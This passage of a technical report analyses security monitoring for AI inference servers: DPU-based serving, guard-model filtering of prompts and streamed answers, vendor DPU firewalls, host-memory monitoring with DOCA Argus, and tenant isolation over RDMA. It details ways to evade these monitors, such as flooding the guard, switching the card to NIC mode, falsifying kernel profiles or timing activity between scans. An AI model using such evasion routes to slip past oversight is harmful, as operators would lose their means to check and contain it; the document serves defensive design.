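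5. After each step of the model, the GPU selects the next token and writes it to memory the DPU can read. If new prompts are waiting and the batch has room, the scheduler pauses the answers in progress, runs prefill for the new prompts and adds them to the batch.
6. The DPU checks the table continually, fetches new tokens, converts them to text and streams them to the user.

NVIDIA's software lets a running GPU program launch only 120 graphs in the fastest mode, fewer than a long answer needs. Blink's scheduler avoids this limit by replacing itself with a new copy each time it reaches 120 launches. The new copy continues from the data in GPU memory.

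Siavashi and colleagues tested Blink on one H100 GPU, with the DPU in a separate machine on a 200 Gb/s link. They compared it with three widely used serving systems. The fastest, TensorRT-LLM, ran the same compiled models as Blink. They mainly measured the 99th-percentile time to first token, averaged over a range of loads. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was 654 ms with Blink and 880 ms with TensorRT-LLM. They then kept most of the host's cores busy with a file compressor and a compiler. Blink's time stayed at 653 ms, while TensorRT-LLM's rose to 16.6 seconds.

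The advantage was much smaller for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where GPU computation takes most of the time. TensorRT-LLM had a shorter median time to first token on that model, at 532 ms against Blink's 786 ms. The researchers also switched off some optimisations in the rival systems, such as reusing cached results for repeated text, because Blink doesn't have them yet. Blink so far runs on only one GPU, and the largest models need many.

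Siavashi and colleagues built Blink for speed, and none of its five design goals concerns security. Judging by the steps above, a filter or log on the host would have nothing to read, because software there no longer handles individual requests. The DPU handles every prompt and every token of every answer in readable form, and it could hold a prompt back by leaving its slot unmarked until a check had finished.

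The server as a whole would still depend on the host. The host loads the model and the scheduler, so an intruder could replace either at startup, and Blink has no stated defence against a host that later reads or overwrites GPU memory. The published steps begin with an HTTP request, so if the connection is encrypted, the DPU or a gateway in front of it has to end the TLS session first.

### How long it takes to judge a prompt

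Filtering takes time because the text has to be judged; the amount of text is tiny by network standards. At full load with the 8-billion-parameter model, Blink processed about 4,500 tokens a second in both directions combined, or roughly 18 kilobytes of text. A 400 Gb/s link can carry 50 gigabytes a second.

Operators filter prompts and responses with guard models, which are AI models that classify text as acceptable or not. Generative guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, generate their verdict one token at a time, as a chatbot would. Encoder guards are usually much smaller and produce a probability after a single pass over the text. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) gives approximate times for both kinds and measures a new encoder with 322 million parameters on a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. The table compares these times with the times for other steps.

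| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large packet passes on a 400 Gb/s link | 84 ns | Calculated from the link speed |
| Blink's scheduler checks for new prompts | 1–5 µs | Siavashi and colleagues |
| Small neural network on a DPU classifies a flow | 2.2–2.5 ms | Lin and colleagues |
| Blink generates one token (medians for four models) | 7.5–29.7 ms | Siavashi and colleagues |
| Chen's encoder guard judges a prompt | 22 ms | Chen |
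| Other encoder guards | 35–50 ms | Chen |
| Generative guards | 200–600 ms | Chen |

A packet rule adds too little delay for users to notice, but a guard model can take longer than the model it protects takes to produce its first token. Blink's median time to first token was 42 ms with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A guard that took 40 ms to check the prompt first would nearly double this, and a generative guard would make it roughly 6 to 15 times as long. With the 32-billion-parameter model, which took 786 ms, a 40 ms guard would add only 5%.

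The server can hide some of the delay by running the guard while the main model processes the prompt, and holding the first token until the guard approves the prompt. This wastes GPU time on prompts that the guard rejects, but the user waits only for the slower of the two.

A simple first check doesn't always save time. In Chen's full system, a conventional classifier on the server's main processor checks each prompt first, and the 322-million-parameter model runs on the accelerator only if the classifier's confidence is below 70%. In a live test, 123 of 130 prompts didn't need the larger model. But the classifier takes 39 ms per prompt, mostly to split the Chinese text into words and compare it with stored examples, and the full system averaged 42 ms. Sending every prompt straight to the accelerator would have taken about half as long. The classifier's main benefit is that it leaves the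 accelerator free for other work.

Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Chen tested the guard on 607 Chinese prompts about law and compliance, where harmless questions often contain alarming words. The model wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 harmless prompts before it was trained on similar questions, and one afterwards. But that training lowered its accuracy on a general safety test from 60% to 57%. Accuracy rose to about 64% only when Chen mixed general material into the training. At a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, an error rate of one in 238 would block about 4,200 of them.

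### Checks that fit on a DPU

Once a DPU has decrypted and parsed a request, many useful checks need only a table lookup or a comparison. The DPU can verify that the customer's key gives access to the requested model, limit the number of requests per minute, and reject requests that are malformed or too long, or that contain forbidden settings. It can also search the text for signatures of known attacks.

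A DPU can also count tokens. The tokeniser that Siavashi and colleagues wrote for BlueField-3 was 8 to 20 times faster than the Hugging Face tokeniser on an Intel server processor, despite the DPU's slower cores. A DPU can therefore enforce a limit in tokens, which reflects the computation a request needs more closely than a limit in bytes. Small text classifiers should also be feasible, since Lin and colleagues ran a neural network for flows on the same card in a few milliseconds. Such classifiers could recognise spam or crude attacks but would probably miss a politely worded harmful request.

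Guard models are too demanding. A generative guard with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. It has to read all of them from memory for every token of its verdict, and BlueField-3's main memory delivers 610 Gb/s, or about 76 gigabytes a second:

14 / 76 ≈ 0.18 seconds per token,

even if nothing else used the memory. Processing the prompt would take additional time.

An encoder reads its parameters only once but still has to do the arithmetic, which is roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 322 million parameters, this comes to

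2 × 322 × 10⁶ × 1,000 ≈ 640 billion operations.

If each of the card's sixteen Arm cores performed an optimistic 80 billion operations a second, they would take half a second and could do nothing else during that time. Chen's accelerator took 22 ms, although the test prompts were probably shorter.

A practical design would therefore split the filtering between the DPU and a guard model on a separate accelerator. The DPU terminates the TLS session, rejects what it can with little computation, and sends the remaining text to the guard model. It releases the prompt once the guard model approves it. If the filter has to keep working after an intruder takes over the host, the guard model's accelerator, like the DPU, must be outside the host's control.

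The operator also has to decide what happens when the guard is overloaded or fails. If the DPU then lets prompts through, an attacker can get past the filter by flooding it. If the DPU blocks them, the same flood shuts down the service.

### Answers that leave one token at a time

Responses are harder to filter than prompts because most chat services stream them token by token, and a harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences.

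The safest method is to hold the whole answer until a guard model has checked it. At Blink's median speeds, a 500-token answer takes between 3.8 and 15 seconds to generate, depending on the model. The user would see nothing during that time, which defeats the purpose of streaming.

At the other extreme, the service can send tokens immediately while the guard reads a copy, and cut the connection if the guard flags the response. A generative guard needs 200 to 600 ms, during which a model producing a token every 7.5 ms sends another 27 to 80 tokens, or a few sentences. An encoder that needs 35 to 50 ms lets through about five to seven tokens. A chat window can delete text it has already displayed, but a program that receives the answer directly keeps whatever has arrived.

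As a compromise, the DPU can check the answer in blocks, for example by holding back 50 tokens at a time and releasing each block once the guard has approved it. Waiting for the first block delays the start of the answer by 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, plus the time the guard takes to check it. A 500-token answer needs ten checks. The guard has to process each block in context, and if it starts from the beginning every time, it processes 2,750 tokens in total, five and a half times the length of the answer. Smaller blocks shorten the initial delay but add to this processing. The DPU also can't recall blocks it has released, so if the answer becomes recognisably harmful only in the seventh block, the user already has the first six.

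Chen describes tools that avoid the rereading, such as ShieldHead and SingProbe, which attach a small classifier to the main model's internal states while it generates the answer. Since the model has already done most of the computation, the classifier adds little. But the classifier only works with the model it was trained for, and it has to run on the same accelerator. An intruder who can change the program on the GPU can also remove the classifier, so this method lacks the independence that a DPU could offer.

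### What DPU firewalls inspect

Several companies sell firewalls that run on BlueField cards in AI servers. NVIDIA names Check Point, F5, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks among the suppliers whose software it has validated for its AI data-centre design. These companies mostly describe control over connections, and their claims about prompts are less specific.

F5's product comes closest to what a prompt filter needs. According to its documentation, F5 offers a proxy on the DPU that terminates TLS sessions, applies access lists, defends against traffic floods and controls token use. Signature-based intrusion prevention is optional. F5 (2025) also advertises a function that routes each prompt to the most suitable model, which requires reading the prompt. F5 attributes this routing to an integration with NVIDIA's model-serving software, so the prompt may well be read outside the DPU.

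Check Point's documents are less clear about where prompts are filtered. Its brochure *AI Factory Firewall* lists access control, intrusion prevention and anti-malware as the network functions on the card. The product announcement assigns prompt injection to a separate web application firewall, which a diagram in *AI Data Center & AI Factory Security Blueprint* (2026) shows at the edge of the data centre. Yet Check Point promises "high-performance AI prompt defense" on the DPU in its press release for the blueprint, reproduced in Digital Terminal's *Check Point Software Technologies Launches AI Factory Security Blueprint*. The card may pass the text to a service elsewhere, but this is a guess.

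Check Point's *AI Factory Firewall Getting Started Guide* (2026) explains that BlueField-3 normally forwards traffic straight to the host. Only traffic the administrator selects goes through the firewall, so a configuration mistake can leave some workloads unprotected. The sample command in Check Point's *Instructions for an End-Customer* gives the firewall six of the card's sixteen cores. Six cores may be enough to check connections, but they are far too few to run a guard model at a useful speed.

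In *Palo Alto Networks Announces Support for NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory*, Ganesan (2026) recommends using a cluster of firewalls at the entrance to the data centre as well as the software on the DPU. Workloads can send selected traffic to the cluster to detect "advanced application-layer threats". Ganesan also promises protection against prompt injection but doesn't specify whether the DPU or the cluster provides it.

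Other products work only on network traffic. Cisco describes a product that enforces rules, at 400 Gb/s, about which workloads may communicate. It planned to make the product generally available in the last quarter of 2026. According to Tech Field Day's summary of a talk, Cisco also said the card can export metadata for every packet instead of a sample. Neither function involves reading prompts. Akamai offers similar rules and describes them as a way to contain prompt injection. If an injected instruction takes over an AI agent, the card limits which other machines the agent can reach.

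Check Point advertises "zero performance impact", which is plausible if it means that the firewall uses none of the host's or the GPU's computing power. Akamai claims that its product adds no latency but gives no test figures. A device that examines traffic on its way through must add some delay, though the delay may be too short to matter.

Two tests have produced figures, both for F5's product. F5 commissioned the first from The Tolly Group, a testing firm. F5's *AI factories need intelligent infrastructure* (2026) reports that the DPU version delivered up to 40% more tokens than open-source alternatives and produced the first token up to 61% sooner. These gains came from directing requests to GPUs with spare capacity, so they don't measure how well the product detects attacks.

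NVIDIA's *Turbocharging AI Factories with DPU-Accelerated Service Proxy for Kubernetes* describes the second test, which the Japanese company SoftBank ran. F5's proxy on BlueField-3 reached 77 Gb/s without using any host cores, while the open-source proxy NGINX used 30 cores to reach 65 Gb/s. The load was ordinary web downloads, 18,000 a second at 75 Gb/s, or about 520 KB each. A streamed chat response consists of messages of about 250 bytes, so a proxy has to handle far more messages for the same volume of data. NVIDIA also doesn't say whether the connections were encrypted, and decryption can be a large part of a proxy's work.

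Neither test measured how many harmful prompts the product caught or how many harmless ones it blocked, and it is unclear whether anyone without a commercial interest has measured this for any firewall on a DPU.

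## Running the monitor on a DPU that the host cannot control

A firewall or log on a DPU is safer than one on the host only if an intruder who controls the host can't change it. The DPU sits inside the same server and serves the host, so their separation depends on the mode in which the operator runs the DPU and on how secure the DPU itself is.

### A second computer in the server

BlueField-3 boots from its own firmware and runs its own operating system, normally Ubuntu Linux. Administrators manage it through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small extra processor that can restart the card and install software on it even when its main system is down. The server has a separate BMC. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a setup in which the card's BMC and operating system share a 1 Gb/s link to the out-of-band management network.

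A reference monitor is a security component that checks every request and that the parties making the requests can't tamper with. *SADRA* (2026) argues that a SmartNIC suits this role because every request to another machine has to pass through it, and its rules can stay out of reach of the host's software. Amazon's Nitro cards and NVIDIA's BlueField already work this way. The classic definition also requires the monitor to be small enough for someone to check completely, and a card that runs a full Linux system and several network services is far too large for that.

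### Who controls the card

BlueField has three operating modes, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* sets out. NVIDIA describes the first two in the table as "host-trusted".

| Mode | The card's Arm cores | Administrator on the host | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive on BlueField-3 | Manages the card as an ordinary network card | SuperNICs (cards for the accelerator network) |
| DPU mode | Run the virtual switch and other services | Can update firmware, reset the card and change its mode | DPUs |
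| Zero-trust mode | Same as in DPU mode | Can use the card but not manage it | None |

In DPU mode, all the host's traffic through the card passes through a switch that the Arm cores control, so a firewall there works as intended. But unless the operator has locked the setting, anyone with administrator rights on the host, including an intruder, can put the card into NIC mode with one command. After the next reset, the Arm cores are inactive and any monitor on them stops running. The server's own BMC can also make this change, and NVIDIA says that route cannot be locked.

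The host may also have access to RShim, an interface for loading software onto the DPU. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms and NIC Firmware Versions*, the RShim driver can send the DPU a new boot image, debug the DPU or open a login console on it.

Zero-trust mode closes these routes. The operator can stop the host from taking ownership of the card's ports, reading its hardware counters, using its tracing tool or RShim, and replacing its firmware. Each restriction is a separate option. NVIDIA's sample command sets the first four but has no option for firmware, so an operator would do well to test whether the host can still replace it. With the restrictions in place, the host sees a standard network card. They can be lifted only from the DPU's operating system or through the card's BMC, although NVIDIA lists the BMC route as unavailable by default.

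The card also blocks the host's network access at startup until the virtual switch has loaded its rules, so a host that boots faster than the DPU can't send unobserved traffic in the meantime. The default rules let traffic through, and the operator has to add any stricter rules.

No BlueField card ships in zero-trust mode, so an operator who installs a firewall on the DPU and changes nothing else is protected against attacks from the network, but not against an intruder who already controls the host.

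### Reading the host's memory

Packets show what a server sends, but not which program sent it. The DPU can identify the program by reading the host's memory over PCIe. It uses direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the host's processor.

Researchers developed this idea to counter rootkits, malicious programs that alter the operating system to hide themselves. A virus scanner on an infected machine gets its list of running programs from the kernel (the core of the operating system), and that list omits the rootkit. Copilot, a research system from 2004, avoided this problem by monitoring the kernel from a card in a PCI slot. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes how the card read kernel memory by DMA, calculated hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the parts that should never change, and reported any difference to a second machine. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention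 and Behavior Profiling* (2023) describes a later system, GRIM, that used a GPU as the monitor.

A monitor can check the kernel's program code by hashing it, because that code stays the same while the machine runs. The list of processes (running programs) changes constantly, so the monitor has to interpret it instead.

NVIDIA sells a modern version called DOCA Argus; DOCA is its software framework for BlueField. The following steps combine NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* and *DOCA App Shield*. *DOCA App Shield* documents an older library that uses the same configuration tool, but it explains the mechanism in more detail.

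1. The DPU loads a profile of the host's operating system. It consists of a map of where the kernel keeps its records and how it lays them out, and a list of the physical addresses that belong to ordinary memory.
2. It reads selected parts of that memory by DMA.
3. The kernel's records refer to one another by virtual addresses, so the DPU also reads the kernel's page tables, which translate these into physical addresses.
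4. Starting from the record of the first process, it follows the pointers from one record to the next.
5. It decodes the name, number, owner, open files and network connections of each process, and compares hashes of programs and libraries with an approved list.
6. A policy engine discards what doesn't matter and reports the rest as events or, if they look dangerous, as alerts.

Argus alerts on hidden processes, programs that weren't in the original container image (the packaged software the workload started from), and remote command lines like those intruders open. It can also alert when a connection sends more data than a set limit, which could help catch the theft of model weights.

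Copilot could only report what it found, but a DPU also controls the host's network connection and could cut it after an alert. NVIDIA's 2026 post *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security* describes a companion product, DOCA Vault. The DPU presents network storage to the host as a local drive, so every request to open, read or write a file passes through the card. Vault decides whether to allow each request using information from Argus about the process that made it.

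### From bytes to processes

*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) defines the "semantic gap" as the inability to reconstruct the meaning of activity inside a virtual machine from the information available outside it. For example, eight bytes of kernel memory may be a pointer, a time or part of a name. The survey is about monitors in the software layer beneath virtual machines, but a DPU has the same problem.

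The profile closes the gap only if it matches the kernel exactly. Under the November 2025 guide, administrators who prepared it by hand had to redo it after every kernel update. They ran the tool on the host itself, at a point when NVIDIA assumes the host is still safe, which it calls "time 0" in its guide to the App Shield agent. An intruder already on the host could have falsified the profile. Since version 3.4 of DOCA, released in April 2026, Argus can build a profile automatically from the kernel's own structures, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for that version. This saves work, but the profile still comes from memory that an intruder may have altered.

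The memory also changes while the DPU reads it. A program on the host can lock a list so that nothing alters it during reading, but *A Survey of Stealth Malware* points out that a device can't take these locks by DMA. Suppose that each read takes a microsecond, and that each process requires four reads of the page tables and one of the record itself. A list of 1,000 processes then takes

1,000 × 5 × 1 µs = 5 ms,

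and the last entry is 5 ms newer than the first. If a process ends in between, the DPU may follow a pointer to memory that the kernel has already reused. Detecting hidden processes is especially delicate. The usual method is to compare two lists that ought to agree, and a process that starts after the first reading and before the second looks just like one that is missing from the first list on purpose. The monitor can read again before it raises an alarm, at the cost of some delay.

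Argus also pauses between scans for a time set by the operator. With a one-second pause, a process that runs for a tenth of a second has only about a 10% chance of running during a scan. In that tenth of a second, a 400 Gb/s link can carry 5 GB. Periodic scans can therefore miss short-lived activity, though some of it leaves traces, such as an entry in the command history.

This makes it hard to interpret NVIDIA's claim that DOCA detects threats "up to 1,000x faster than software-only agentless approaches". An agentless tool monitors a machine without installing a program on it, for example by periodically examining copies of its disk. NVIDIA doesn't specify the tools it compared, the attack or either detection time. A thousandfold improvement would mean detection within 3.6 seconds if the other tool ran once an hour, or within 86 seconds if it ran once a day. The comparison also leaves out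 ordinary security software on the host, which can react as soon as a program starts, unless the intruder has disabled it.

### Depending on the host for the right addresses

Reading kernel memory from outside works only if the DPU translates addresses the same way the host does. Some newer servers use page tables with five levels instead of four. App Shield doesn't support these, so its users have to switch the fifth level off. Argus gained support for five levels in DOCA 3.1, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for that release.

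A more serious dependency is the host's IOMMU, a circuit that translates the addresses PCIe devices use and can restrict each device to certain parts of memory. Argus needs to read memory from the whole system, so NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* requires the IOMMU to be in "passthrough" mode, which leaves addresses unchanged, or, on servers without virtual machines, switched off. Either setting weakens a protection against faulty or malicious devices.

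The host's kernel controls the passthrough setting. An intruder who controls the kernel could in principle restrict what the DPU can read, or point it to the wrong memory. From DOCA 3.4 on, Argus reports problems with memory access, so a blocked read should be noticed, but a read that returns plausible data from the wrong place might not be. The requirement is also awkward for bare-metal rental, where the customer gets the whole server and installs the operating system. The operator can ask for passthrough in the contract but can't set it without the customer's cooperation.

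The DPU uses DMA to read host memory, which NVIDIA describes as "the authoritative source of truth for system activity". This avoids the false answers that a compromised kernel gives to programs. But the kernel also writes the records that the DPU reads, so an intruder inside the kernel can edit them, for instance by giving a malicious process a harmless name. Comparing hashes and lists makes such edits harder to conceal. Vault has the same weakness because it relies partly on what Argus has read to decide who may open a file. The host must send its request through the card, but it may be able to misrepresent which program made it.

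### What Argus does not cover

The connection records in the November 2025 guide cover only TCP, the protocol of ordinary network connections. The guide doesn't list RDMA connections, so the alert for excessive data wouldn't apply to gradients or KV caches sent over RDMA.

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't state that Argus reads accelerator memory. The guide refers throughout to host memory, and NVIDIA emphasises that Argus takes information only from kernel structures, to protect privacy. That description may be too narrow, because Argus's outputs include the commands a user has typed, which the Linux shell normally keeps in its own memory. The App Shield documentation suggests that accelerators are outside App Shield's reach. Its list of memory regions keeps the DPU away from memory-mapped I/O, the address ranges through which devices appear on the PCIe bus. Other devices normally reach a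 GPU's memory through one of these ranges.

NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for DOCA 3.5, released in July 2026, says that Argus "now provides key GPU metrics" without any software on the host. NVIDIA doesn't explain how Argus obtains these metrics or specify what they are. They could be temperatures and utilisation or something more revealing.

The hardware doesn't rule out access to GPU memory from the DPU. In Blink, the DPU writes prompts into GPU memory by RDMA, but Blink's software on the GPU server has prepared that memory for it. A security monitor would need access without the workload's cooperation. A programmer working with BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 reports finding no clear example or authoritative guide for reading a local GPU's memory from the DPU, in a question on NVIDIA's developer forum titled *Can the DPU Arm Directly Access GPU Memory on the Same Host?* Even with access,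 the monitor would need a map of the GPU's data structures, as it does for the kernel's.

Argus can therefore identify the process that started a model and see that process's command line and open files, but there is no evidence that it can read the weights or prompts in GPU memory, or determine what the GPU is calculating. If a program runs permanently on the GPU, as Blink's scheduler does, the host process that launched it may look idle while the GPU serves thousands of requests or starts network transfers itself.

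In November 2025, Argus supported only hosts with x86 processors, which excluded NVIDIA's own AI servers built around its Arm-based Grace processor. By mid-2026, it supported those servers too.

### BlueField Astra

In many AI servers, the DPU handles north-south traffic and storage, while the accelerators exchange data through separate SuperNICs that the DPU doesn't control. Software on the host has traditionally configured the SuperNICs, so in a bare-metal rental the customer, or an intruder who has taken over the customer's system, has some control over the equipment meant to isolate that system from others.

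NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra in January 2026 to close this gap. *Redefining Secure AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA BlueField Astra* describes a design for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, in which each server's BlueField-4 DPU has a dedicated link to each of the server's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. An operator sends rules to the DPU over the management network. The DPU passes them to the SuperNICs over the dedicated links, and the SuperNICs apply them in hardware. The host can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot access their settings.

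NVIDIA's statement that the DPU now "controls all network I/O" refers to the control plane. The payloads still travel directly between the accelerators and the SuperNICs, without passing through the DPU. Inspecting them on the DPU would be difficult anyway, because a server with eight 400 Gb/s cards, common in the previous generation, can send 3.2 Tb/s, four times the 800 Gb/s at which NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can enforce policies.

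Astra lets an operator decide which machines may communicate over the accelerator network, for example to keep tenants apart, even if the host is hostile. Like a flow table, it can't distinguish gradients from stolen weights on a permitted connection. NVIDIA writes that the DPU can also "monitor" the SuperNICs, but doesn't specify what the DPU can observe. NVIDIA's description covers the network cards but not NVLink.

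Separate rules for the accelerator network give little protection if the host they restrict can change them, and Astra solves that problem. But it also gives the DPU control of both networks, so an intruder who takes over the DPU gains much more than before.

### Getting around the DPU

NVIDIA's claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies that BlueField enforces is fair in zero-trust mode if the intruder uses only ordinary administrator commands on the host. It is too strong as a general claim because it assumes that the DPU has no exploitable flaws and that the operator has configured everything correctly.

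Flaws in the card's firmware are the most direct problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in both BlueField and ConnectX cards, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A local user with access to a virtual function (the share of a card that an operator gives to one virtual machine) could send crafted input to the card's command interface and possibly run code on the device. Zero-trust mode removes management functions from the host, but a tenant must still be able to send the card commands to use it. The tenants that the card is supposed to restrain can therefore reach any error in how it handles those commands.

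NVIDIA disclosed another flaw with the same score in July 2026. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* places it in the software that lets BlueField-3 emulate a standard network device for virtual machines. An attacker who exploited it could write data of their choice to memory locations of their choice, and might then be able to run code.

The management side has had problems too. In 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a flaw that let an attacker with local access change a BlueField's configuration without proper authorisation. TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency team, reported a vulnerability in the BMCs of BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 that might let an attacker take control of the system. These notices aren't evidence of actual attacks, but together they make it hard to defend the claim that the host cannot control the DPU.

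A compromised DPU is also more dangerous than a compromised network card. Argus runs in a privileged container to read the whole system's memory. The DMA software on BlueField can copy data in both directions, as *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes for BlueField-2. An intruder on the DPU might therefore be able to change the host's memory as well as read it.

Patches help only if operators install them. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists updates that NVIDIA released on July 28, 2026. But a company that gets its updates from its server supplier may not receive the ones for its DPUs. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) provides fixed software for several ConnectX cards but refers customers to NVIDIA for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3, which have the same flaw. Updating can also be disruptive. NVIDIA's sample configuration for Argus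 moves all work off a server before changing the software on its DPU, so the server's accelerators sit idle during each update.

Configuration mistakes may be a more likely cause of failure than an expert attack. Besides choosing the wrong mode, an operator can forget to change the BMC's default password, which NVIDIA publishes in its deployment guide along with an instruction to change it. The same guide requires one shared BMC password for all the DPUs that its management software controls, so a single leak could expose all of them. Unless the operator configures Argus to send its findings to another machine, they stay on the DPU, where an intruder who gets that far could delete them.

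Some of this is also true of any security product, but the extent of the dependence on the manufacturer is specific to a DPU. *TNIC* (2025), a research design for a trustworthy network card, assumes that attackers may control the host and try to reprogram the card, but that the card's manufacturer and supply chain can be trusted. Attestation, in which a protected part of the device produces a signed report of the firmware the device is running, can reduce the trust a buyer has to place in the people who handle the card after it leaves the factory. In July 2026, NVIDIA added a way for the host to request this report from BlueField-3 over PCIe. A valid report can show that the card runs the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that this firmware is free of errors or hidden functions.

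Operators can buy DPUs from companies other than NVIDIA. Chang and colleagues mention Intel's E2200 and AMD's Pensando Salina 400, which also combine general-purpose cores with a packet-processing pipeline. A DPU from a second supplier could independently check north-south traffic. Astra, however, relies on dedicated links between NVIDIA cards, in a rack where NVIDIA also makes the accelerators. The flaw that INCIBE described affected both the BlueField and ConnectX families, so a single future flaw could compromise both the DPU that sets the rules and the SuperNICs that enforce them.

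## Keeping tenants apart on shared cards and networks

BlueField Astra puts the rules for tenants' traffic out of the host's reach, but the operator must still decide what the rules should prevent. Tenants on a shared cluster need guarantees that nobody else can reach their machines, read or write their memory, or slow their work down. These three guarantees depend on different parts of the hardware, so a cluster can provide one without the others.

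How much tenants share depends on what they rent. Tenants who rent whole servers share switches and storage with others, but not network cards. Cheaper arrangements put several tenants on one server, in virtual machines or in containers (packaged programs that share an operating system), so these tenants share the network card as well.

### Separate networks on the same cables

Operators can give each virtual machine or container its own virtual function, which is a share of a network card. Each virtual function has its own queue pairs and its own records of registered memory (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025, *Noisy Neighbor*). The card's embedded switch, not the virtual function itself, restricts where a tenant's packets can go. The switch follows rules from the host on an ordinary card and from the Arm cores on a DPU.

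Operators often give a tenant a private network across many servers by wrapping the tenant's packets in other packets. In the common VXLAN format, a device at the edge of the network puts the whole Ethernet packet inside a new one that carries a 24-bit network number, enough for 16.8 million separate networks. The device at the other end removes the wrapping and delivers the packet only to machines on that network. The wrapping adds 50 bytes, or about 1.2% for a large RDMA packet.

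The operator's control software assigns the network numbers, but they are not secret, so the protection depends on which device writes them. If the host wraps the packets, an intruder who controls the host can write any number. If a DPU or the nearest switch wraps them, the tenant never handles the outer packet.

InfiniBand uses partition keys for the same purpose. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit key, of which 15 bits identify the partition and one distinguishes full from limited members. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, an administrator assigns servers to partitions, and the subnet manager, the program that configures the network, writes the keys into the cards. If the operator has enabled enforcement by the switches, the subnet manager also writes the keys into the neighbouring switch ports. The hardware drops any packet whose key doesn't match its table. An application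 can only choose among the keys already in its card's table.

Full members of a partition can communicate with every member, but limited members can communicate only with full members. An operator can make a storage server a full member and its customers limited members, so that customers can reach the storage but not one another.

The subnet manager fills in these tables using the identity number that each card reports, and a card under hostile control could report another card's number. The subnet manager won't configure devices with duplicate numbers, but this can also cut off the card the number belongs to. NVIDIA suggests giving the subnet manager a fixed list of which card belongs at each switch port. The operator has to update this list whenever the network changes. Where customers rent whole servers, NVIDIA also offers settings that stop the host from sending management packets and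 changing the card's configuration.

Slingshot, a supercomputer network made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), uses both the switch and the host to keep tenants apart. Each virtual network has a number, and the operator can configure the switch to forward a packet only if the sending and receiving cards both have access to that packet's network. The driver on the host decides which programs may use the card's access. It checks the user's identity only when a program creates a communication endpoint, because later traffic bypasses the operating system.

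Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025) show in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* that this check doesn't work for containers, because a user who is the administrator inside a container can adopt any user number there. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running containers on many servers, also starts all containers under a single user. Friese and colleagues changed the driver to identify a container by its network namespace, a number that the kernel assigns and the container can't change. They also wrote a service that gives each job its own virtual network. The service waits 30 seconds after a job ends before reusing the network's number, so that a program slow to shut down doesn't end up in the next tenant's network. In tests on two servers, the changes affected throughput and latency by less than 1%.

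An intruder who controls the host's kernel could bypass the driver and use every virtual network open to that server's card, including those of other tenants on the server. The switch would still block access to all other networks.

### A remote key works for anyone who has it

Separate networks can't protect tenants who have a legitimate reason to reach the same machine, such as a shared storage server. There, the protection depends on how the server's network card handles RDMA requests. Xing, Hsu and colleagues list the checks in *Bedrock* (2022):

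1. The request must name a queue pair that exists on the server.
2. It must contain the correct remote key for a registered region of memory.
3. The address must lie within that region.

A tenant with a connection that the card accepts needs only a valid remote key and an address to read or write the memory, because the card doesn't check whether the key was issued to that tenant. Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, consider this suitable for supercomputers whose users trust one another, but risky in a public cloud.

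Keys can leak through a programming mistake, and they are easier to guess than their length suggests. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) tested RDMA's built-in protections. In a talk, Taranov (2021) listed ten vulnerabilities and six working attacks from that study. Some cards issued queue pair numbers in sequence and remote keys in a predictable pattern. Operating systems normally place programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, but this doesn't protect memory that a program has opened to RDMA.

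Theft is also hard to detect afterwards, because the server's processor takes no part in an RDMA read and so doesn't log it. Simpson's *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists unauditable data accesses as one of the main obstacles to secure RDMA storage.

#### Narrowing what a key can open

Protection domains stop a tenant from using someone else's key over its own connection. A protection domain ties a group of queue pairs to a group of memory regions, and the card rejects a request if the key and the queue pair belong to different domains. A memory window is narrower and ties a piece of memory to one queue pair. NVIDIA says the card checks keys in silicon, so even an intruder with full control of the host can't turn the check off.

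But the check separates tenants only if the server's software has put them in different protection domains. Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source RDMA systems use a single protection domain for everyone. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems they examined used memory windows.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest short-lived keys that cover only the memory a task needs. Creating a new key for every transfer can add little delay. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *MTRDMA* that registering a memory region took about 20 µs in their tests. Sending the 1.3 GB KV cache from Ganjihal's example takes at least 26 ms at 400 Gb/s, so a 20 µs registration would add less than 0.1%, although a region that large may take longer to register. However, until a short-lived key expires, it still works for anyone who presents it over an accepted connection.

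#### Checking where a packet came from

None of this helps if an attacker can insert packets into another tenant's connection. An RDMA packet contains the destination queue pair's number but not the sender's. If a forged packet has the victim's network address and the expected sequence number, the server's card treats it as the victim's and applies the victim's permissions. Forging an address requires administrator rights, which customers who rent whole servers normally have. Tenants on the same server may already share a network address.

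Xing and colleagues' Bedrock system makes the network switch check each packet's source address. The switch has a table of which address belongs at which port, and drops packets that arrive at the wrong port. An attacker can change the address in a packet but not the cable it comes through, so the check works even if the attacker has full control of a separate server.

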